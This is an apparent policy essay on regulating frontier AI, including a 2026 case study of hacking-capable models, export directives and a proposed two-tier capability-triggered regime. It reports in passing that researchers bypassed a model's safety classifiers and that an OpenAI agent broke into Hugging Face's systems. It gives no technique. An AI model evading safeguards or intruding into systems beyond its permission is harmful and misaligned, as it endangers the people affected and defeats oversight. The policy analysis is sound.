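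Checking registration would work well for a model that customers reach through a company's servers, because software could do it each time. With a downloaded open-weight model, there may be no sale and no seller to ask, and Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check when it uses one internally. A hobbyist or a criminal wouldn't check. Registration typically fails by listing the cooperative companies but missing the developer who matters. The list can also mislead people who take a registration number for a sign of approval.

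Self-certification requires the developer to declare that its model meets a standard. This takes little of the regulator's time, and a penalty for false statements gives the developer a reason to be careful. But developers tend to believe in their own products, so a company may certify a model in good faith after a weak test. A regulator who sees only the certificate can't tell how good the test was.

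Random audits can make self-certification more reliable. Suppose the 36 staff choose 15 of 300 developers each year and spend 480 days on each, so that a developer has a one-in-twenty chance of a thorough audit. If ignoring the rules saves $200,000 a year and an audit always discovers it, the fine has to exceed $4 million before cheating stops paying:

$200,000 ÷ 0.05 = $4 million

If audits discover only half the violations, the fine needed to deter them doubles. A single fine at California's maximum of $1 million would have an expected cost of $50,000. The necessary fine might also be more than a small developer owns, and a company that would go bankrupt at $1 million won't be deterred any further by $8 million. Choosing audits partly by risk would make the most worrying developers more likely to be audited, and a power to stop distribution would deter small firms more than a fine they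 can't pay.

Licensed private auditors add enforcement capacity without the state having to hire more staff. Hadfield proposes regulatory markets, in which private companies develop and sell regulatory services to AI developers under government oversight. If ten such companies together supervised the 300 developers, the 36 staff would have 720 days of staff time for each company. Illinois already requires large developers to pay for outside audits, and the EU uses private "notified bodies" to assess some high-risk products before sale. Marcelin explains that these bodies must be independent of the companies they assess.

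Formally independent auditors can still miss fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone for years, although TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved its quality system. The auditors reviewed the company's procedures during visits it knew about in advance, and the company hid the silicone. Several hundred thousand women received the implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. An AI auditor that reads a developer's safety framework but never tests the model could fail the same way. The regulator would have to repeat some of the auditors' tests itself, make surprise visits, and withdraw licences from auditors who missed too much. It would also have to wait until there were enough competent auditors.

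Liability needs the fewest officials, because the people harmed bring the case and a court decides it. It works well for harms that are limited and easy to trace, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's records, but poorly for a pandemic. The victims would have to prove which model the attacker used, which might be a copy that someone altered anonymously. Even if they did, a start-up that spent $800,000 on training could never pay for the damage. Compulsory insurance would bring in a company with more money and a reason to inspect the developer first, but the insurer would need to hire the same scarce testers as everyone else.

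## A test case: AI that finds software vulnerabilities, 2026

AI that finds vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let attackers in, is the best real test of these designs so far. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model from the public because it was so good at finding them. By September anyone could download a Chinese model that was nearly as good at finding flaws, though probably still worse at exploiting them. In between, the US government tried a voluntary review scheme and then an export order.

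### From Mythos Preview to the June order

Anthropic's Mythos Preview could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across the major operating systems without human help, according to CSIS. The UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Under a scheme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected partners so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems first.

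The Trump administration came into office promising to free AI from government constraints, but in May Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described it as preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. CAISI, which already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. HPCwire reported that the companies would provide versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, and that CAISI could test them in classified settings. Those terms address two problems with capability tests by letting evaluators see what a model can do without its refusals and ask it about secret matters.

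On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told officials to build a classified test of hacking ability, and told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models score high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The trigger is based on capability and doesn't mention revenue or training compute. A developer could then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

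All of this was voluntary, and the order stated that nothing in that section authorised compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to cut off users' access to two models.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which use the same underlying model. It released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to Glasswing partners. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking.

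Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received the directive requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive gave no specific details of the danger. Reuters obtained a copy, and Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, reports its warning that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The directive set no test score that Anthropic could aim for or dispute.

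Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell a company it needs a licence when an export might be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often sent private letters of this kind to chip exporters about particular customers, but never one this broad.

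The legal basis for an order covering every foreigner in the world looks weak. The second ground concerns only certain countries. The department had also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls in three published opinions, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend those controls to remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

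The department relaxed the directive on 26 June, when it let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the rest on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes this to a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and to closer work with the government. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt warnings about new ways around their safeguards, and computing power for tests. The new classifier blocks ordinary users' harmless programming requests more often than before.

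Anthropic's best argument against the directive is a comparison with other models. In one case in the Amazon report, Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them succeeded. The evidence behind the directive therefore didn't distinguish Fable 5 from models that the government left alone.

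The government did have some reason for caution. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and officials couldn't know within three days of release whether a small gap in those safeguards would lead to a larger one. Anthropic says it didn't, because the classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, and the technique unblocked only requests of that kind. A pause of a few days while CAISI checked this would have been easy to defend, but eighteen days without a published standard is much harder to justify, particularly because for the first two weeks the directive also took Mythos 5 away from the partners using it to fix their systems.

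Anthropic has since proposed a way to score such bypasses. The score depends on how much more an attacker can do with the technique than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first of these. A company shouldn't have the final say on a scale used to judge its own products, but a government could adopt a similar scale and publish the score at which it would act.

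### Releases held back on unspecified criteria

On the day the department relaxed the directive, OpenAI confirmed that it would limit its new GPT-5.6 models to organisations vetted by the government. There was no public order this time, but Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration.

Critics concluded that the voluntary scheme had become compulsory in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, called it a de facto licensing regime. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models the government would approve. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the administration regularly prevented releases on "unspecified criteria".

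The finished framework did little to answer them. On 3 August the White House said it had met its deadline but wouldn't publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials showed it to selected companies but did not let them photograph it. According to people briefed on the meeting, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model had to be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but the framework did not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". In September a source told Axios, in another *Scoop* (2026), that the definition amounted to officials telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner listed its open questions.

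A government can reasonably keep the questions in a hacking test secret, because developers could train on public questions and the test may itself describe methods of attack. But it can still publish what the test measures, who decides, how long a decision takes and how to appeal. Without that information, a capability trigger is less predictable than a compute threshold, which any developer can check against its own records. The largest companies can at least ask officials they already know. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller laboratories, which had no part in the meetings, are unhappy about the lack of information.

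ARI's plan includes a better procedure for emergencies. Named senior officials could immediately halt a release or recall a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under this procedure, the government would have had to defend its evidence about Fable 5 by 15 June.

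### How quickly other models caught up

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the same month as the directive. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that it matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, and it cost about half as much to run as GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Opus 4.8 (Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026)). But CAISI judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The results differ partly because the tests measured different things. Finding a flaw in code is easier than building a working attack from it, and CAISI's exploit test, described earlier, showed a large gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview.

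In July, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). The model was at the centre of that month's dispute over open weights.

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. An expert quoted by Baptista and Chen believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai used the time to test the model with vetted security partners, then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It had also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, a restriction it could enforce only on its own servers.

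Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports state-of-the-art results on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, and more than double GLM-5.2's performance on tests of exploiting them. To match Mythos Preview on CAISI's exploit test, GLM-5.3 would need about 2.7 times GLM-5.2's score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier, which, counting from August, means January or February, before Mythos Preview. An open-weight model therefore caught up at finding vulnerabilities within about four months, but there is no good evidence that one had matched Mythos Preview at both finding and exploiting them by then. This fits AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months.

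Closed models had also improved by then. On 1 December AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The network had stronger defences than the one Mythos Preview broke into in April, and AISI had not planted a way in. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result measures what they can do, not what an ordinary customer would get.

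It is much harder to say what defenders achieved in the meantime. Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview from April. The June order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share newly found flaws and organise repairs, and told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. But there seems to be no public count of the flaws Mythos found that were then fixed. Lambert describes an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities, which led to the "Black October" mentioned earlier. Each report gives defenders a chance to repair something, but attackers can also use it to learn where to look, and a hospital that hasn't installed the patch is no safer than before. The four months were useful, but nobody can yet show that they were enough.

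### Five triggers applied to four cases

The table applies five possible triggers to Mythos 5, GLM-5.3, a small model that a start-up makes from GLM-5.3, and a firm that runs GLM-5.3 on its own servers. The revenue trigger uses California's $500 million threshold. An asterisk marks an answer that depends on compute figures the developer hasn't disclosed.

| Trigger | Mythos 5 | GLM-5.3 | Small derived model | Firm using GLM-5.3 |
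|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | Yes | No | No | No |
| 10^26 FLOP | Very probably* | Probably not* | No | No |
| 10^25 FLOP | Almost certainly* | Unclear* | No | No |
| Measured hacking ability | Yes | Depends on the pass mark | If it passes the test | Only if the law covers deployers |
| Duty on hosts | No, because Anthropic keeps the weights | Yes, for the host | If someone uploads it | No |

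All the triggers except the duty on hosts would probably have covered Mythos 5. California's transparency law already applied to Anthropic in April. The government had difficulty that summer because no law gave it a clear procedure for judging a dangerous model and, if necessary, stopping its release, and a better trigger would not have fixed that.

Whether GLM-5.3 crosses the compute thresholds depends on facts that only Z.ai knows. The model has 320 billion parameters. If it used all of them for every token and trained on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1, the usual formula gives 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well above the EU's threshold. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If GLM-5.3 used a tenth, the total would be 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. Doubling the training data wouldn't change either result. Neither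 figure includes later training, but that would have to be very large to bring the total to 10^26.

The later training matters more than these totals suggest. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to the training that followed. A law that counted only pre-training would have treated the two models as identical, although one was more than twice as good at exploiting flaws. A capability test can detect the change, but only if somebody runs it again, since a certificate issued to GLM-5.2 in June would have been little evidence of what GLM-5.3 could do in August.

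Z.ai also writes that hacking ability developed faster than it expected, which weakens the argument that later developers can predict what their models will do. Axios had reported that Chinese laboratories were deliberately training for cyber tasks, so the improvement itself can't have been a surprise. But a company that expects a capability may not know when it will appear, and would need to test during training as well as at the end.

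Whether GLM-5.3 meets a capability trigger depends on which skill the trigger measures. A trigger based on finding flaws would cover it, but would probably also cover many useful tools for checking code, such as Cisco's open-weight Antares models, which search for vulnerabilities (The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). A trigger set at Mythos Preview's level of exploitation might miss GLM-5.3. Exploitation is the better trigger because it is closer to the harm, but it would probably leave some worrying models uncovered for a few months.

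The federal framework doesn't cover GLM-5.3, however well the model performs, because it excludes open models. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models, since it relies on companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington. His argument applies to Z.ai, but it doesn't justify exempting an American company that publishes an equally capable model. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they might remove the exemption.

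A duty on hosts would have been more useful in August. Z.ai chose to wait two weeks, but nothing required it or the next developer to wait. A certificate rule like the one suggested earlier for biology would have made American hosts wait for an approved tester. In 2025 the administration considered a much harsher rule that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Few companies would have taken that risk, so the rule would have worked much like a ban.

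Almost none of the rules would cover the small derived model. Suppose the start-up distils GLM-5.3 into a model with 8 billion parameters, using 200 billion tokens. That takes about 10^22 FLOP, or roughly $7,000 at the rental price used earlier, plus the cost of generating the training text. The model would fall far below every size trigger. A capability trigger would cover it if it kept enough of GLM-5.3's skill, but a regulator would first have to learn that it exists. Besides the start-up, only a host is likely to know, so a duty on hosts would not help if the start-up never uploads the model.

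Firms that use such models are often defending themselves. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agent broke into its systems. A rule that made every user of a capable hacking model file an assessment would have slowed Hugging Face's response, and criminals would have ignored it. For this capability, at least, the law should leave most deployers alone and punish people who break into computers, which is already a crime.

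### Why biology may be different

Hacking ability is unusually easy to measure. Evaluators can run an exploit against a copy of the software and see within minutes whether it works. In biology, they have to rely on the written questions and slow laboratory trials described earlier, so a capability trigger that worked well for GLM-5.3 might be much less reliable there.

The same difference may affect how fast the skill spreads. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can score each attempt, as it can with code, and this probably helped Z.ai improve GLM-5.3 without a new base model. Nobody can score thousands of laboratory experiments a day that way, which could make the lag longer in biology. But much of the dangerous knowledge may be in published papers, which a smaller model could learn from or look up. Half a year is a reasonable guess for the lag in hacking, but there is little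 reason to expect the same lag for pathogens.

Restricted release also helps less in biology, because defences against pathogens take much longer to develop than software patches. A bank with early access to Mythos can fix flaws in its software before others get the same ability, but a hospital would have nothing comparable to fix if it got early access to a model that can design pathogens.

Finally, software attacks are frequent and usually recoverable, so governments can learn from their mistakes. They could impose a clumsy order on Fable 5, see that weaker models had the same ability, and withdraw the order 18 days later with tolerable disruption. In biology, the first clear evidence that a government has set the threshold too high may be an outbreak. That strengthens the earlier case for accepting more false alarms in biology, even though the evidence for any particular threshold will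 be worse.

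## Combining duties for frontier developers with capability-triggered rules

Every trigger either missed some dangerous models or risked burdening many harmless developers when applied to the hacking models of 2026. A law could instead have two tiers. In the first, frontier developers, identified by their size or training compute, would look for new dangers and report them. In the second, a government agency would confirm the most serious dangers and list them. Baseline duties would apply to any model with a listed capability, whoever built it.

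Suppose a leading laboratory finds that its new model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. It reports this to the agency, which repeats the test and lists the capability. A year or two later, a start-up trains a model with the same skill for $800,000. The start-up is far too small for the first tier, but it would have to test its model and add safeguards before releasing it.

The first tier would impose demanding duties, but only on perhaps ten companies. The second could cover hundreds, so its duties would have to be light. The design also depends on leading companies usually reaching dangerous capabilities first and other developers taking some time to follow.

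### Why leaders usually reach a danger first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why both conditions should usually hold. Their model connects spending on training to performance in two steps:

performance = f_a(f_h(spending))

The inner function, f_h, converts dollars into arithmetic operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The outer function, f_a, converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. Progress in either makes a fixed level of performance cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard benchmark cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Progress in either also lets a fixed budget buy more performance, which they call the performance effect.

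Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a $1 billion training run, and the cost of reproducing it falls 15× a year, the rate implied by the best guesses given earlier for software and chips. A company with $10 million can train its own version after about 1.7 years, and a group with $100,000 after about 3.4. If the cost falls only 4.5× a year, they need about three and six years. A laboratory that still spends $1 billion on each run benefits from the same progress, so by then it may already have developed another dangerous capability.

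Real leaders also gain an advantage by increasing their budgets faster than others do and keeping their best algorithms secret. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design in 2019 but published almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

Some exceptions matter for biology. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. A university group could therefore be the first to build a specialised model with a dangerous skill. Leaders can also lose their advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so there is little left to improve. Instructions for making a known pathogen may have a similar ceiling, because a stronger model can add little once the instructions are correct and complete.

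For these reasons, and because leading companies can miss dangers in their own models, the agency should accept evidence from university researchers, hosts and rival companies as well as from frontier developers.

### How much time regulators get

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious people. This period can be shorter than the years that training costs alone would suggest, because most people can download a model instead of training one. Open-weight models have recently matched leading models at hacking after four to seven months. If the first developer publishes its own weights, or a spy steals them, the period may end at once.

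Six months is very little time for a government. Suppose the developer takes one month to test its model and report the danger, and the agency takes two more to confirm it. That leaves three months for small developers to learn about the screening test and for defenders to prepare. If the agency needed a year of ordinary rulemaking after confirming the danger, the baseline duties would begin nine months after an open-weight model gained the capability.

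Congress could avoid this by writing the baseline duties into the statute in advance. The agency would only have to decide whether a capability met the standard for listing, and its decision could take effect within weeks, with a right of appeal afterwards. Early reporting matters just as much. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill introduced on 25 June that would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. To give the most warning, such a duty should start when a company discovers a dangerous capability in a model it uses internally, which may be months before release.

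The government also has to use the time well. Pilz and colleagues warn that leading companies may not build defensive tools unless somebody pays them to, and that some tools would need legal permission, for instance to act on a sensitive network without waiting for a person. Leading companies could also agree to pause work on a capability, but this would work only while few developers had it.

### What the law would have to specify

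A regulator should decide what goes on the list, and a technical body such as CAISI should do the testing. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) suggest a similar division for Britain. They would consider keeping AISI separate from an independent regulator and having it advise that regulator, because companies might cooperate less with AISI if it could punish them.

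The agency should list a capability only if at least one model has shown it in a test with the model's safeguards switched off, and if misuse could plausibly cause severe harm. This would prevent the agency from listing dangers that have only been forecast. Evidence about biology will often be weaker because laboratory trials take months. In those cases, strong results on written tests could justify a provisional listing that expires after a year unless better evidence supports it.

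Each listing would also need a measurable level of ability and a cheap screening test. The table shows a possible set of duties.

| Who | Before a capability is listed | While it is listed | After the listing ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Look for new dangers, secure its models and report to the regulator | The same, plus tests for the listed capability | The same as before listing |
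| Any other developer | Nothing | Screen highly capable models before release, then fully test and safeguard any that the screening flags | Nothing |
| Host | Nothing | Ask for a certificate before publishing a highly capable model | Nothing |
| Company selling access to a model | Nothing | Keep the safeguards working and act on reported misuse | Nothing |
| Other businesses and private users | Ordinary criminal law | Ordinary criminal law | Ordinary criminal law |

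As with the host certificates suggested earlier, a general benchmark score could determine which models count as highly capable, and a separate rule could cover models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Screening makes the second tier affordable. If 300 small developers each had to run a full test, at the assumed cost of $100,000 per test, they would spend $30 million. If each first ran a $1,000 screening test (also an invented figure) and 20 then needed the full test, the total would be $2.3 million.

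Deciding when a listing should end is harder. One answer, following the earlier marginal-risk argument, is to end it once the capability is available everywhere. SB 53 has a limited version of this rule. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the final amendments, the act exempts risks from information that a model provides if a public source already gives it in substantially the same form. That makes sense for a fact in a textbook, but it shouldn't exempt a model that can look at a failed experiment and explain what went wrong, because no textbook does that for a particular reader.

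Availability is also a bad test on its own because it rewards the first developer to evade the rule. One company could publish a dangerous model without permission, and every competitor could then argue that the duties no longer served a purpose. The agency should also consider how much harm an attacker could still do. A listing for hacking could expire after two years unless the agency showed that important software was still exposed, while a listing for help with pathogens could continue until the agency decided to remove it.

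Judging how much harm is still possible requires measuring how well society can cope, which few governments do. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure resilience to advanced AI. It first defines an outcome, such as resilience to a particular kind of shock, and then identifies the capacities and resources expected to affect it. For hacking, an agency might track how quickly hospitals install security updates.

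A frontier developer that has tested and secured a model under the first tier should automatically count as meeting the baseline duties for that model, so that it isn't regulated twice. The rule suggested earlier for altered copies would spare most people who adapt the model from testing it again. All hosts should accept the same certificate, so that a developer doesn't have to repeat the test for each site.

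### Which laws and bills combine the two designs

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom commissioned an expert report on how California should regulate frontier AI. The report describes four kinds of threshold, based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used to build the model (such as training compute), the model itself (such as its score on a hacking test), or the model's impact (such as its number of commercial users). The experts recommend choosing whichever kind fits the purpose of the rule. They advise against relying on training compute alone. They also advise against using ordinary measures of company size, because a small company such as DeepSeek can build a very influential model.

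They also point out that developers know some of these facts before training and others only after release. That is a good reason to base the first tier on compute or spending, since it has to protect models during training, and the second on test results. But a menu only guides the design of such a law and doesn't specify which thresholds to combine.

The experts also raise the problem of companies deciding for themselves whether a law applies to them, which would affect the second tier most. An earlier New York law on automated hiring tools let employers do this, and very few published the audits it required. Small AI developers might do the same if nobody else checked their screening results.

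California considered a modest step towards a second tier. A clause in an earlier version of SB 53, quoted by CSIS, dealt with developers that had fewer resources or were well behind the frontier. If the attorney general decided that these developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, he would have had to send the legislature a proposal for managing it promptly. But he could not have counted them as large developers under the law until the legislature passed another law.

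CSIS compares this clause to the EU's power to designate smaller models, but the clause would have been weaker. The Commission can impose duties by designating a model, whereas the attorney general could only have asked for new legislation. The clause would still have been useful, because it would have made a named official responsible for watching smaller developers and set a deadline, though a vague one, for requesting legislation. CSIS suggests that Michigan could adopt something similar and drop the lower cost threshold in its own bill.

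The version of SB 53 that became law has a weaker mechanism. According to a California Assembly analysis (2025), the final amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will send the legislature recommended changes each year. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the aim is to keep the definitions focused on frontier models, frontier developers and well-resourced frontier developers. The department therefore has little reason to look for dangerous models elsewhere. Yet the legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025), like the Illinois bill described earlier, warn that smaller companies' models may one day require further legislation.

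ARI's blueprint for a federal law would create a strong first tier but no second tier. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models. Government examiners would check each developer's safety practices against federal standards. Developers would also report on how far they had automated their own research, both every quarter and within four business days of any major change. These reports could give the government early warning of new dangers.

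The blueprint would have the regulator eventually define frontier models by their capabilities. That would change which developers had the full set of duties, without creating lighter duties for anyone else. ARI deliberately limits the plan to a handful of well-resourced developers. If the regulator kept to that aim, the law would still not cover the start-up with the $800,000 model.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Obernolte and five co-sponsors introduced in July, has explicit tiers, but they depend on the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One co-sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, said the bill focused only on the handful of companies developing the most advanced models. A Senate draft might come closer to adding a second tier based on capability. Stan (2026), in *Senate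 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators want a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block models. This power could work as a capability rule, but only if it applied to developers of every size.

| Law or proposal | Duties for leading developers or models | Duties for dangerous capabilities in other models | True combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | Yes | None | No |
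| SB 53 with the dropped clause | Yes | None until the legislature acted on a report | No |
| ARI's blueprint | Yes | None | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, by size | None | No |
| EU AI Act since December 2026 | Yes | A ban on tools for making sexual images, for providers of any size | Yes, for one kind of harm |

The EU is the only one of these to combine the two designs in law, through its systemic-risk duties and its new ban on undressing tools. The combination was almost accidental, because legislators added the ban years after the original act, in response to a harm that was already common. They also wrote the banned capability into the statute, so extending the ban to AI help with pathogens would require new legislation.

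No American bill with a comparable second tier appears close to passing. Even the bills aimed mainly at large developers have moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

### Defences that work whichever model an attacker uses

Both tiers try to influence what models can do or who can get them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that such measures aren't enough, because they become less practical as smaller groups learn to train advanced models, sometimes fail, and prevent good uses as well as bad ones. Society therefore also needs to adapt to capabilities that have already spread.

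They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes people less likely to use a capability dangerously, for instance by threatening them with prison. Defence stops or limits the first harm once somebody tries to do so. Remedy reduces the damage that follows. If someone used a model to plan a biological attack, a DNA supplier's refusal to fill their order would be a defence, and enough hospital drugs and beds would be part of the remedy. None of these measures depends on which model the attacker used.

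DNA screening is one of the most promising defences. Laboratories commonly order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Screening can stop an attacker whether the instructions came from an open-weight model, a closed model or a textbook.

In practice, screening orders for synthetic DNA has worked badly. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at MIT used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the fragments. Better software can help a good deal. In 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening programs missed many of them. After updates, the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

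Even at a 3% miss rate, an attacker who tried 50 different designs would have a 78% chance of getting at least one through if the attempts were independent. Real attempts wouldn't be fully independent, and the failed orders should attract attention if suppliers share their records. But a supplier that doesn't screen at all would make the other companies' efforts largely pointless. A law requiring every supplier to screen orders would therefore probably do more good than another improvement in the screening software.

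Software patching has a longer record, which shows that time alone isn't enough. Microsoft released a free fix for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. Defenders had about two months to install it before the WannaCry attack on 12 May, which used the flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted many British hospitals. A critical period of six months could be wasted in the same way if nobody helps hospitals and small utilities use it.

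Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more optimistic about software in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. For years, automated tools have been far better than people at finding some kinds of flaws, and anyone can download them. They came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the change was painful, with teenagers taking major websites offline, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. They recommend testing those systems with AI and paying researchers who report flaws.

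They also argue that if restrictions on models can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months, the urgent priority is to prepare for its arrival. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. This is a strong argument against spending most of a regulator's effort on keeping old capabilities scarce, but a much weaker one against the first tier, because defenders prepare better when they know what is coming. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think that testing models before release could give defenders more time, if governments did it well.

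Resilience is politically harder to achieve than restrictions. A government can restrict a few AI companies with one order, as one did in June, but improving defences takes money and cooperation from many agencies, local governments and private firms. Kapoor and Narayanan think this helps explain why the United States has done so little to improve them.

Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker one. Where attackers have this advantage, they think governments may have to limit the spread of the capability itself. This fits the case for keeping biological listings in force longer than hacking ones. Ritchie and colleagues propose another combination for Britain, pairing a regulator for the most advanced AI with specific defences against the misuse of biological design tools.

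### A public list of dangers

Listing a capability could tell attackers what to look for. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar problem with regulating dangerous algorithms, since describing an algorithm well enough to regulate it might reveal valuable secrets to a foreign government. The problem is smaller for capabilities because a list can name an outcome, such as helping a novice grow a dangerous virus, without explaining how a model does it. Terrorists also already know that such help would be useful.

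The announcement would still confirm that at least one model had succeeded. The agency could reduce the risk by withholding the model's name and the test questions, and by warning defenders before it published the listing. It couldn't keep the listing secret for long, because hundreds of developers would need to read it to comply.

The list might also grow. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that supporters of restrictions should specify in advance how far they would go, because otherwise each advance in AI will bring demands for more control. A second tier is especially prone to this, since adding one more capability or one more form always seems like a small step. The law could let the agency add capabilities but leave new duties to Congress. It could also limit the number of listings, so that the agency had to take an old danger off the list before adding a less serious new one.

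ARI's blueprint would end the whole scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Until then, safety standards could not fall, and regulators could add to the kinds of risk covered but not remove any. That is reasonable for a few rich companies that might otherwise weaken their own promises, but in the second tier it would keep small developers under rules for dangers that had already passed.

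### Pre-emption and private possession

A federal law could remove the second tier without replacing it. The House discussion draft could do this by blocking state laws for three years, and the Senate draft would also override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the House plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If Congress regulated only the largest developers and overrode state rules for everyone, a state that discovered a dangerous model from a start-up could do very little about it.

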